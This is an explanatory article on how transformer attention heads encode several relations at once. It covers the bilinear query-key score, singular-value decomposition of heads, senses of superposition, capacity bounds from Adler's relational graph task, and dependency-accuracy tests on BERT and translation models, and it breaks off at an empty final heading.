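# Attention heads that encode several relations at once, and how to separate them

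## What an attention head computes and how it can hold several relations

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of its computation runs on each token separately. Attention heads score pairs of tokens and move information from one token to another according to the scores. Small models have around a hundred heads and large ones have thousands, and each head learns its own scoring rule in training.

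Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network produces its output, and they would like a short description of each head's rule. Some heads have one, such as "attends to the previous token", but many don't. The same head may link a verb to its object in one sentence, two words of similar meaning in another, and a word to its earlier copy in a third. Here, a relation is any property of a pair of tokens that raises or lowers a head's score for that pair.

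Heads that encode several relations are hard to study because their attention looks much the same whichever relation produced it. They also complicate ablation, the standard experiment in which a researcher disables a component or replaces its output and checks what the model can no longer do. The results are harder to interpret because ablating a head that serves four purposes impairs all four at once.

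Training does not require each attention head to learn only one relation, and the arithmetic inside a head leaves room for many. The usual introduction to transformers nevertheless suggests that heads encoding several relations should be rare. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the architecture, used eight parallel heads in each layer so that the model could attend to different kinds of information at different positions, which averaging hinders in a single head. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lists relations such as those between "I" and "my", "he" and "goes", "buy" and "sell", and animals of the same class. It remarks that one set of weights can hardly capture so many, and concludes that separate heads for separate kinds of relation are convenient, but it also notes that nobody specifies which head learns which relation.

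### From tokens to attention weights

Each token position in a transformer has a vector that begins as an embedding of the token. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information to one another through it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

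Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at the attending token and $x_j$ the residual stream at a token it may attend to. A head does four things.

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a weight matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and each $x_j$ by another to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Both are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. Their length is the head dimension, $d_{head}$.
2. It takes the dot product of query and key. This is the attention score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$.
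3. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, using the softmax function: $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$. These weights are the attention pattern.
4. It adds up what it reads from the attended tokens, in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the residual stream of the attending token: $h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this computation splits into two parts. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the scores and form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only in the last step and form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended token and how it writes it out. They justify studying the two separately with a thought experiment. If you run a model made only of attention layers, record every attention pattern, and run it again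 with those patterns held fixed, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. All of attention's nonlinearity therefore comes from the QK circuit, which is also the circuit that encodes relations. The OV circuit affects whether the rest of the network can tell two relations apart, which is covered later.

The softmax makes the ratio between two attention weights depend only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score in a row therefore changes none of the weights, so a score is meaningful only relative to the others in its row.

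Most models divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ before the softmax. *Attention Is All You Need* justifies this by the variance of the dot product, which is $d_{head}$ if the entries of the query and the key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With 64 dimensions, the dot product has a typical size of 8, and a softmax over numbers that large puts nearly all the weight on one token. Models that generate text also use a mask so that each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, while models such as BERT, an older design for analysing text, let tokens attend in both directions.

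### The score as a sum of separate terms

Substituting the formulas for query and key into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j .$$

This is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$ when the other is fixed. If the residual stream at the attending token is a sum of two parts, the score is the sum of the scores each part would produce alone.

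The matrix $W_{QK}$ is as wide as the residual stream, but it is a product that passes through a bottleneck of only $d_{head}$ numbers. Its rank, the number of independent directions it can respond to, is therefore at most $d_{head}$. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, call this the head's rank budget. A matrix of rank $R$ is always a sum of $R$ simple pieces, and a standard technique, the singular value decomposition, finds one such set. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use it to write the score as

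$$s_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \sigma_r\, (u_r \cdot x_i)\,(v_r \cdot x_j), \qquad R \le d_{head}.$$

Each term multiplies how far the attending token lies along one direction, $u_r$, by how far the attended token lies along a partner direction, $v_r$, and scales the product by a fixed strength, $\sigma_r$. If $u_1$ picks out verbs that are missing an object and $v_1$ picks out nouns in object position, the first term is large for verbs and their objects. The second term can use an unrelated pair of directions and respond to a different relation, and the head adds all the terms together.

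Only experiments can show whether trained heads use their terms this way. The directions would have to line up with features, where a feature is a direction or small subspace of a model's activations that represents one recognisable property. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this in a toy model small enough that they could observe every feature. They gave it 100 features in a 50-dimensional space and trained one head to attend whenever any of 20 particular feature pairs was present, with a different target strength for each pair. After training, each of the 20 pairs had its own pair of singular vectors, and the strengths $\sigma_r$ followed the targets. This shows that gradient descent can pack 20 relations into one head and keep them separate. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the experimenters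 had written the 20 relations into the training target.

A language model's features have to be found, commonly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used SAEs to break attention scores in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into contributions from pairs of features. One of their prompts mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends at "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads responsible, they found two separate contributions to the score. A "Mary" feature at the attending token interacted with a "token after Mary" feature at the attended token, and a "name of aunt or uncle" feature interacted with itself across the two positions. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with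 "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. A single product of two directions cannot produce two strong interactions with weak cross terms, so at least two terms are needed. The researchers say there are several others that this account omits.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) reported something similar in *Beyond Components* for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model in which $d_{head}$ is 64. In head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), one singular direction separated people's names from action words such as "went" and "gave". Another had high values on named entities, often higher at the first mention. The strongest responded 20 to 25 times more to the first token of the sequence than to any later token. These are properties of single tokens, so each describes at most one half of a relation, but they show that the directions within a head can carry quite different content.

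The formula needs extra terms for many real models, which add constant vectors, called biases, to the query and the key. Multiplying out $(W_Q x_i + b_Q) \cdot (W_K x_j + b_K)$ gives three extra terms. Two of them do not involve $x_j$, so they are the same for every attended token and the softmax removes them. The third, $b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$, depends only on the attended token. It gives the head a fixed preference for certain tokens, regardless of which token attends. Kamath and colleagues saw such a preference, for names in general, in the "Aunt Mary" heads.

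Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score depends on the distance between the tokens. Sanyal and colleagues show that the rotation re-weights directions the head already reads and adds no rank, so the limit of $d_{head}$ terms still holds.

### A worked example with two dimensions

In a simplified example, a head with $d_{head} = 2$ and no scaling uses coordinate 1 for "is the object of this verb" and coordinate 2 for "is similar in meaning". The first is a dependency relation, a labelled grammatical link between two words. The second is semantic similarity, which depends on what the words mean and not on the grammar of the sentence.

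In the sentence "The dog chased the fox that others hunted", let "chased" be the attending token and, to keep the numbers small, let "fox", "hunted" and "The" be the only candidates. The query for "chased" is (2, 1), which gives the object relation twice the weight of similarity in meaning. "Fox" is the object of "chased", so its key is (1, 0). "Hunted" is close to "chased" in meaning, so its key is (0, 1). "The" is neither, so its key is (0, 0).

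| Attended token | Key | Object term | Similarity term | Score | $e^{score}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| hunted | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

(Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$, as a real head would, flattens the weights to about 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. And since "fox" and "hunted" come after "chased", only a model without the mask could have this pattern. In a text generator the later words would have to attend back to "chased".)

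Limited evidence could support an incomplete description of this head. Someone might call it a verb-object head with some noise if they saw only its attention pattern, or a similarity head if they tested it on a sentence with no object.

A word with a different key, (0.5, 1), perhaps one that is less clearly an object but very similar in meaning, scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2. This is the same score as "fox", so the head gives it the same weight, although half of the score now comes from similarity. The score therefore does not identify the relation behind it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the dot product is a single number and hides how the two tokens interact.

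A word that fully satisfied both relations would have the key (1, 1) and a score of 3. Scores add, so the unnormalised weights multiply, giving $e^3 = e^2 \times e^1$, or 20.1 = 7.39 × 2.72. If such a word joined the other three, it would take about 64% of the attention, leaving 24% for "fox", 9% for "hunted" and 3% for "the". Relations in one head thus strengthen each other more than one would expect from their scores. A head with two moderate terms can behave almost as if it required both relations at once, provided that some token in the context has both. Otherwise, the attention goes to tokens that have one.

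The example labels its coordinates, but the coordinates of a real head have no labels and no special status. Rotating every query and key by 45 degrees leaves all the dot products unchanged. The query (2, 1) becomes roughly (0.71, 2.12), the key of "fox" becomes (0.71, 0.71) and that of "hunted" becomes (−0.71, 0.71). "Fox" still scores 2, now as 0.5 + 1.5, and "hunted" still scores 1, as −0.5 + 1.5. The attention is the same, but each coordinate now responds to both relations. So a researcher cannot tell what a head does by examining its 64 query dimensions one at a time, and instead has to find the directions along which the relations lie, if they are separable at all.

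### Three things that "superposed" can mean

Writers on attention often call a head's functions "superposed", but they use the word in at least three different senses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a survey, shows how easily these senses are confused. Under the heading of polysemanticity, it observes that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and that one head in a four-layer model serves several functions. It then argues that if heads exhibit superposition, ablating one of them disrupts several unrelated functions at once. The conclusion is right, but it requires only that the head serve several functions, and it would hold even if the head had more dimensions than it needed.

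A **polysemantic head** carries out several unrelated behaviours, while a monosemantic head carries out one. These labels describe what a head does across the whole range of text, not how it does it. The number of terms in the score doesn't determine which label applies. The "Aunt Mary" heads combine at least two interactions, but on that prompt both help to find the same name. This is a case of induction, in which a token attends to whatever followed its own earlier occurrence in order to predict a repeat. Two relations that always serve the same purpose may amount to a single behaviour.

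**QK superposition** occurs when the relations in one head need more than $d_{head}$ dimensions, so they overlap and interfere. The two-dimensional head above had exactly enough dimensions for its two relations. With a third, such as "is an earlier copy of this word", the best arrangement spreads the three directions evenly around the plane, 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A query of (2, 0), which should concern only objects, still gives an object a score of 2, but it now gives each word with one of the other two relations a score of −1 instead of the correct 0. The key of a word that has all three relations is the sum of the three directions, which is (0, 0), so the head cannot distinguish that word from "the".

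Lee and colleagues produced this condition on purpose. They trained single heads, with $d_{head}$ set to 8 or 16, to pick one item out of sixteen by matching two hidden properties, and varied the number of dimensions each property needed. When the two properties together fitted into $d_{head}$, each component of a property in the query interacted only with its counterpart in the key. When they no longer fitted, components of the two properties began to interact with each other. The heads still mostly picked the right item, perhaps because the softmax gives most of the weight to the highest score, so small errors in the other scores have little effect.

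In **head superposition**, one behaviour is spread over several attention heads, so that none shows it clearly when examined alone. Researchers illustrated this with a toy experiment on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They generated data from five artificial heads, each with its own sparse attention pattern, and trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce it. The evidence in real models is still indirect. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divided the attention weights into parts, found that these mostly extended across all the heads of a layer, and called this weak evidence of shared computation.

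Polysemanticity, QK superposition and the splitting of one behaviour across several heads can occur separately. A head with 64 dimensions and three simple behaviours is polysemantic but does not need QK superposition. A monosemantic head can still be one of several that together carry out one behaviour.

### Why a head can do what a neuron cannot

The idea of superposition in attention heads comes from the study of neurons, but heads differ from neurons in an important way. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on a tool for inspecting heads, explains that an attention head can be polysemantic without any superposition.

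These neurons belong to a transformer's other main type of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works within one token position. A neuron computes a single number $a$ from the residual stream and writes $a\,w$ back into it, where $w$ is a fixed vector. Suppose a neuron has a high value for both legal language and recipes. It writes in the same direction in both cases, and only the length can differ, so later layers need the values of other neurons to distinguish the two. When the meaning of one unit depends on others like this, the units are in superposition by definition. A polysemantic neuron that is useful to the network is therefore always part of a superposition.

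A head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors $W_O W_V x_j$, which vary with the attended token within a space of up to $d_{head}$ dimensions. One behaviour can write to one part of that space and a second behaviour to another. A later layer that reads only the first part then receives only the first behaviour's output, without needing another head to separate them.

Luger and colleagues study an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three behaviours. The model's tokeniser splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same with long words that the tokeniser splits, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also attends from one line break to the previous one, as part of computing line width. These behaviours have no obvious connection. When the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys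 and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, the three behaviours formed distinct clusters in each plot.

The argument requires the head to write the three behaviours to distinguishable places, and the clusters in its outputs show that it does. They don't prove that no other head takes part. Luger and colleagues say they have not determined whether this head is polysemantic with or without superposition across several heads, which they call attention superposition. They know of no confirmed example of it in a real language model. The argument about outputs does not address the separate question of whether the head has enough room for all its relations.

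The argument also has a limit. In the output formula, the vector $W_O W_V x_j$ depends only on the attended token, not on the relation that led to the attention. This is not a problem in the year-and-newline head, because each behaviour attends to its own kind of token (a "1", a fragment of a word, or a line break), so the token identifies the behaviour. But if "chased" attends to "fox", the head writes the same vector whether "fox" scored 2 as an object or as a near-synonym.

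Elhage and colleagues had already found that this frequently causes errors in models with a single attention layer. A head that learns to continue "keep … in" with "mind" and "keep … at" with "bay" attends to "keep" in both cases, so its output is the same in both. It must then also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In a deeper model, later layers can correct some of these errors using information from outside the head, because the residual stream at the attending position still contains the word "in" or "at". Different output directions keep two relations apart only when the relations lead to different kinds of token.

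## How many relations a head has room for

The number of relations a head can hold depends on what counts as a relation. A head with $d_{head} = 64$ has at most 64 terms in its score, but those 64 dimensions may be enough for a couple of thousand unrelated word pairs if small errors in the scores do no harm. On the other hand, a single relation can need every dimension of the residual stream.

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, worked out the limit for a list of arbitrary pairs. (The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.)

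### Relations as the edges of a graph

Adler's task, Relational Graph Recognition, starts with $m$ items, such as the tokens of a vocabulary, and $m'$ arrows between them. An arrow from one item to another means that the first should attend to the second. The layer receives a context, any selection of the items, and must find every arrow whose two ends are both present, using the same weights for all contexts.

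The items and arrows form a directed graph, and Adler calls each arrow, or edge, a relation. "Pair" is a clearer name, because a relation such as "is the capital of" would need one arrow for every capital.

The total key dimension, $D_K = h \times d_{head}$, limits how many relations a layer's heads can encode, where $h$ is the number of heads in the layer and $d_{head}$ is the key dimension of each head. Splitting the same $D_K$ into more or fewer heads barely changes the number of weights or the compute needed for the attention scores.

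A counting argument gives the smallest budget that could work. The layer's query and key weights contain $2\,d_{model} D_K$ numbers, where $d_{model}$ is the width of the residual stream. There are $\binom{m(m-1)}{m'}$ ways to draw $m'$ arrows between $m$ items, and each needs its own setting of the weights. If every weight carries a fixed number of useful bits, there are enough settings only when

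$$D_K \;\gtrsim\; \frac{m'}{d_{model}} \log\frac{m^2}{m'},$$

where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to a constant factor". The width $d_{model}$ is in the denominator because each extra query dimension brings another $d_{model}$ weights in which to store pairs. Adler also proves the bound without counting bits, by assuming weights of limited size and a fixed gap between the scores of true and false pairs. Both proofs apply to the ordinary softmax.

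Adler's construction comes close to this lower bound. It needs a $D_K$ of order $(m'/d_{model} + \Delta)\log m'$, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of arrows that leave or enter any one item. For sparse graphs in which no item has far more arrows than average, this matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

### Storing pairs with random signatures

In the simplest case, every item has one target and is the target of one item, so $m' = m$. The embeddings are one-hot, so each item has its own dimension of the residual stream and $d_{model} = m$. A single head can then store all the pairs.

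1. Give every item a signature, which is a random list of $d_{head}$ values, each +1 or −1.
2. Use the item's own signature as its key.
3. Use the signature of the item's target as its query.
4. Count a pair as present if its score is above $d_{head}/2$.

An item's query is identical to its target's key, so every term in the dot product is +1 and the score is exactly $d_{head}$. Any other key is unrelated to the query, so the terms are +1 or −1 at random and mostly cancel, leaving a score of order $\sqrt{d_{head}}$.

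With 64 dimensions, a true match scores 64 and a false one typically scores about 8 above or below zero. Roughly 1 false match in 26,000 reaches the threshold of 32. Since 10,000 items have about 100 million false pairs, nearly 4,000 of them would reach it. With 128 dimensions, the rate falls to about 1 in 150 million, and the expected number of errors is below one. Doubling the width roughly squares the error rate, so a width of order $\log m$ is enough even though the number of false pairs grows as $m^2$. Omitting items from the context only makes the task easier, because it removes wrong candidates without changing the other scores.

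A head of rank 128 can store 10,000 pairs. The pairs share all 128 dimensions, in nearly perpendicular directions, rather than each having its own. If each pair counts as a relation, this is QK superposition, and the small scores the head gives to false pairs are the interference.

### Why several small heads beat one large head

Real vocabularies have far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the embeddings overlap. Adler models them as random unit vectors. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d_{model}}$ in size, or 0.036 when $d_{model}$ is 768.

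The first step of the construction is meant to undo the compression. It compares an item's embedding with the embeddings of all the items, which gives 1 for the item itself and a leak of about ±0.036 for each of the others. Each leak mixes a little of a wrong signature into the query or key. If the head serves $B$ pairs, the squares of the leaks add up to about $B/d_{model}$. This sum is 1 for 768 pairs but 13 for 10,000, against 1 for the correct signature, so with 10,000 pairs the query is mostly noise.

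The worst noise in the score comes from leaks in the query multiplying leaks in the key. Its size is of order $(B/d_{model})\sqrt{d_{head}\log m}$. A true match scores about $d_{head}$, so the head can tell true from false only if

$$d_{head} \;\gtrsim\; \left(\frac{B}{d_{model}}\right)^2 \log m .$$

A single head that handles all $m$ pairs needs about $(m/d_{model})^2\log m$ dimensions, so its width grows roughly with the square of the number of pairs. Splitting the pairs among $m/d_{model}$ heads, with $d_{model}$ pairs each, reduces this to about $\log m$ dimensions per head and $(m/d_{model})\log m$ in total. Adler points out that the single-head figure holds only for this construction, so a better single-head design might need fewer dimensions.

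The advantage of small heads also depends on how the layer combines them. If it added their scores, several heads would be equivalent to one wide head, because a sum of dot products is the dot product of longer vectors. In Adler's main version, the layer takes the highest score among the heads for each pair, so a head with a low score adds no noise.

The softmax has a similar effect, since each head normalises its own scores, but the construction then needs another factor of $\log m$. For one token to get nearly all the weight, the gap between its score and the others must grow with the logarithm of the number of other tokens. After the usual division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, the gap grows only as $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, so the width must grow as the square of the logarithm.

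The same kind of noise arises between tokens in a single context. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, calculated that with $N$ random keys and no softmax, the ratio of noise to signal is about $N/d_{head}$, so the head width must grow in proportion to $N$. The exponential in the softmax magnifies the difference between a true match and the noise, which reduces the required width to order $\log^2 N$.

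### What happened in trained layers

Adler trained single layers, taking the maximum over heads, on 64 to 512 items, with embeddings of 16 to 64 dimensions and contexts of 16 items. As $D_K$ increased, accuracy stayed low and then jumped to nearly perfect within a narrow range. The smallest $D_K$ that succeeded was close to $1.19\,m\log m/d_{model}$, and this fit accounts for 94% of the variation. The heads in these layers had between 5 and 24 dimensions, with a median of 11. A single head often failed at every width Adler tried, for example with 256 items in 32 dimensions. When Adler kept the number of items fixed but gave each one up to 16 targets, the required $D_K$ grew with the number of pairs.

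A more realistic test used a full transformer layer and the frozen embeddings of 6,144 common tokens from GPT-2 Small. A fixed random rule gave each token a partner. The context had 16 slots, each holding the sum of two token embeddings. Given a token, the model had to find the slot containing its partner and name the other token in that slot. One slot always contained everything the model needed, so attending to several slots had no benefit.

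Layers with two or more heads improved steadily as the budget $D_K$ grew, and the best came close to perfect accuracy at 512. Single-head runs at 256 or 512 dimensions either collapsed to zero accuracy or stalled at about 81%. The collapse must be a failure of training, because a wide head can reproduce anything a narrower one does, and single heads with 128 dimensions did not collapse. So the experiment supports using several heads, but only part of their advantage is clearly due to capacity. Very narrow heads, such as the eight heads of 8 dimensions that Adler made from a budget of 64, could also be a handicap.

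### An estimate for 10,000 pairs

For $m = m' = 10{,}000$ and $d_{model} = 768$, the scaling $m'\log m/d_{model}$ gives

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9.21}{768} \approx 120$$

dimensions with natural logarithms, or roughly two heads of width 64. A layer of GPT-2 Small has twelve such heads.

This estimate leaves out constants, which could change the answer a lot. Logarithms to base 2 would give 173 dimensions. The extra logarithm in the softmax construction would give about 1,100, more than the whole layer has, although Adler doesn't know whether that factor is necessary. For the test with GPT-2 embeddings, the simple formula gives 70 dimensions and the softmax one about 610. Accuracy began to level off only around 512 dimensions, so the simple formula's figure was probably too low for that task.

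The 120 dimensions are also a total for the layer, which the construction would divide among 13 heads of about nine dimensions each. For one head of the usual size, $d_{head} = 64$, the noise condition gives about 2,000 pairs. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since it again ignores constant factors.

### Other results on narrow heads

Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that a head with fewer dimensions than the sequence has tokens cannot produce every attention pattern. Their smallest example has two tokens with one-dimensional embeddings, 1 and 0. The second token's scores are zero whatever the weights, so it always divides its attention equally between the two tokens and can never put 75% on one of them.

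Narrower heads did slightly worse in practice. With the number of parameters fixed, the large version of BERT scored 90.9 on a question-answering test with 8 heads of width 128, and 90.5 with 32 heads of width 32.

Most attention patterns in trained models are sparse, with each token attending to only a few others. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller proved in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (2021) that for sparse patterns the width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Their proof fixes the weights and chooses token vectors that produce the desired pattern. A head in a language model is more constrained because it must use the vectors that earlier layers produce.

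In recent tests, language models with wider heads were better at finding information in long texts. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, varied the number of heads in the layers that attend to the whole context while keeping the total width fixed. On retrieval tasks with about 4,000 to 262,000 tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 35.9 with heads of width 128 and 50.9 with heads of width 512. They trained only one model of each kind at this size, but three runs per width of a smaller model gave the same ranking. Pretraining loss hardly changed with head width.

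So Adler's preference for small heads doesn't carry over directly to language models, likely in part because more tokens compete for attention. Adler's contexts had 16 items, and in the softmax analysis the minimum width grows as the square of the logarithm of context length. Ignoring constants, that is about 8 dimensions for 16 tokens and 156 for 262,144. This can't be the full explanation, since the widest heads also did best at 4,000 tokens. When Tokui and colleagues froze the attention weights during the final training on long texts, the models with wider heads still improved more, apparently because their other components adapted better.

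### Pairs and rules

Adler's bounds apply to arbitrary pairs in one layer, and the most detailed results replace the softmax with a maximum over heads. For someone studying a real head, the assumption of arbitrary pairs matters most, because many relations follow a rule.

Suppose that 10,000 words belong to 100 topics of 100 words each, and a head attends between words on the same topic. This relation covers 990,000 pairs. By Adler's formula, an arbitrary list of that many pairs would need nearly 6,000 dimensions. But if the residual stream already has a direction for each topic, the head can match topics with at most 100 dimensions, and fewer if it tolerates some noise. The figures differ because the formula gives a lower bound on the dimensions that would be enough for any set of 990,000 pairs, and most such sets follow no rule, so the number of pairs a head can store doesn't measure how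 many behaviours it can have.

Some rules do need many dimensions. A head can match tokens on the same topic using few dimensions, but it needs many to always find the token closest in meaning. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) studies a head that has to attend to the vector nearest to its own. One head as wide as the vectors can do this to any accuracy by taking their dot product directly. If the heads are narrower and the error has to be very small, the number of heads needed in a single layer grows exponentially with the difference between the vectors' width and the heads' width.

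Their experiments used the opposite task, finding the farthest of 16 vectors with 64 dimensions. One-layer models learned it with heads of width 64 but failed with heads of width 32, even when they had 128 of them. The vectors were spread evenly across all directions, so every dimension was equally important. Similarity between words may depend on far fewer directions, in which case a narrow head could approximate it well.

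How many rules fit into a head therefore depends on how many dimensions each rule uses, which may be only a few. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on data with five independent factors represented each one in its own subspace of about two dimensions. A head of width 64 could match 32 factors of that size before they had to overlap, as the two properties did in the toy head of Lee and colleagues.

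## Testing a head for named syntactic and semantic relations

The bounds on capacity don't determine which relations a trained head has learned. The oldest way to find out is to test for relations that linguists have already named. A researcher takes text in which the grammatical links are marked and counts how often a head's strongest attention follows one of them. The method needs little compute and no extra training, and most of the early evidence about heads with several functions comes from it.

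### The procedure

The text needs a dependency parse, which a parsing program usually produces. In a parse, every word except the root of the sentence depends on exactly one other word, its governor. In "The dog chased the fox", "fox" depends on "chased" as its object, and the second "the" depends on "fox" as its determiner. (Linguists also call the governor the "head" of the link, a term unrelated to attention heads.) The test then has five steps.

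1. Convert attention between tokens into attention between words. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, add up the weights that go to the pieces of a split word and average the weights that come from them, so each word's attention still sums to one.
2. Choose a relation and a direction, such as from objects to their verbs.
3. For every pair of words in that relation, check whether the attending word gives its largest weight to the other word. Researchers usually ignore special tokens, such as the separators that BERT places between texts.
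4. Divide the number of hits by the number of pairs.
5. Repeat the count for a rule that ignores the words and always guesses the commonest relative position for that relation.

The result of step 4 is the dependency accuracy. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, write it as

$$\mathrm{DepAcc}_{l,d,A} = \frac{\left|\{(i,j) \in E_{l,d} : j = \arg\max_k A_{ik}\}\right|}{|E_{l,d}|} .$$

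Here $A$ is the head's attention pattern, and $E_{l,d}$ is the set of word pairs with label $l$. The direction $d$ determines which word in the pair is attending ($i$) and which is attended to ($j$). The $\arg\max$ picks the word with the largest weight.

The rule in step 5 is the positional baseline. English adjectives usually come right before their nouns, so for the adjective-noun relation the baseline always picks the next word.

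Suppose a researcher tests a head on five short sentences, from object to verb. The commonest position for the verb is two words back.

| Sentence | Object | Head's strongest attention | Baseline's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the fox | fox | chased (right) | chased (right) |
| They sold the house | house | sold (right) | sold (right) |
| The committee rejected the plan | plan | committee (wrong) | rejected (right) |
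| She read a long letter | letter | read (right) | a (wrong) |
| He likes music | music | likes (right) | he (wrong) |

The head's accuracy is 4/5 (80%), and the baseline's is 3/5 (60%). The last two sentences are the most informative because a head that always attended two words back would have failed on both.

Five pairs are too few for a conclusion, but the test doesn't need much text. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that ten parsed sentences were enough to pick heads that beat the baseline on most relations within a clause. They measured the accuracy on different sentences, a sensible precaution because the base version of BERT has 144 heads, and the best of them will look good on almost any small sample.

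The formula doesn't limit a head to one relation, so a researcher can repeat the count for every label and look for heads that beat the baseline on several. Each dependent has one governor, so a head could in principle score 100% on all relations from dependent to governor. In the other direction, from governor to dependent, a verb with a subject and an object can give its largest weight to only one of them. If every verb had both, the head's accuracies on the two relations could not add up to more than 100%.

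The two-dimensional head in the first worked example encodes both the object relation and similarity, but dependency accuracy would detect only the object relation.

A measure that sums attention weights loses less information. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) describes one called dependency alignment, which is the share of a head's total attention that falls on pairs linked in the parse. Computing this sum separately for each dependency label would give a score for each relation, so a head's second-strongest relation would also show up.

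### Early results from translation models and BERT

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. They tested the 48 heads in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, for four relations: subject, object, adjectival modifier and adverbial modifier. They called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than the positional baseline.

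In an English-Russian model trained on film and television subtitles, the best head for finding an object's verb was right 84% of the time, compared with 46% for the baseline. The best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time, compared with 45%. The best head for linking adjectives and nouns scored 81%, but the baseline scored 80%, so the result is little evidence that the head tracks syntax.

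Accuracy depended on the training text. In a model trained on data from the WMT translation competition, accuracy from verb to subject was only 45%, against a baseline of 35%. Voita and colleagues suspect that grammatical person is the reason. First- and second-person subjects make up about half of the subjects in the subtitles and 9% in the WMT text, so identifying the subject is probably more useful for a model trained on subtitles.

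A few heads passed the test for more than one relation, and pruning produced more of them. When the researchers trained the subtitle model to switch off most of its encoder heads, some functions moved to the remaining heads. Heads that had attended to a neighbouring word began to follow dependency relations as well. So when a model has fewer heads, each head can encode more relations.

Clark and colleagues ran the test on BERT with parsed newspaper text. No head was good at syntax overall. The best head found the right governor for 34.5% of words, while always guessing the next word gave 26.3%. But some heads were very accurate on a single relation. One linked determiners to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy (baseline 51.7%), and another linked objects to their verbs with 86.8% (baseline 40.0%). They concluded that particular heads specialise in particular relations.

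Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) came to the same view in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* after testing BERT and the related model RoBERTa. They found heads that specialized in some relations, but no head that parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

The results of Clark and colleagues are also weak evidence that one head can encode several relations. Head 4-10 (layer 4, head 10) was the best of all 144 heads on four relations: noun compounds, adjectival modifiers, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. The governor in all four is most often the next word, so the head may do well partly because it tends to attend to the next word. On noun compounds it barely beat the baseline, at 70.4% against 70.2%. But on passive auxiliaries, as in "was sold", it scored 82.5% against 40.5%, a gap that position doesn't explain. The published table lists only the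 best head for each relation, so it would omit a head that came second on several relations but first on none.

The share of heads that count as syntactic depends heavily on the criterion. In their survey, Limisiewicz and Mareček report 0–8% for a study that required a head to reproduce whole parse trees, 15–19% under Voita and colleagues' rule, and 46% for Limisiewicz and colleagues' work on BERT. The criterion explains only part of these differences, because the studies also used different models.

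### Multipurpose heads

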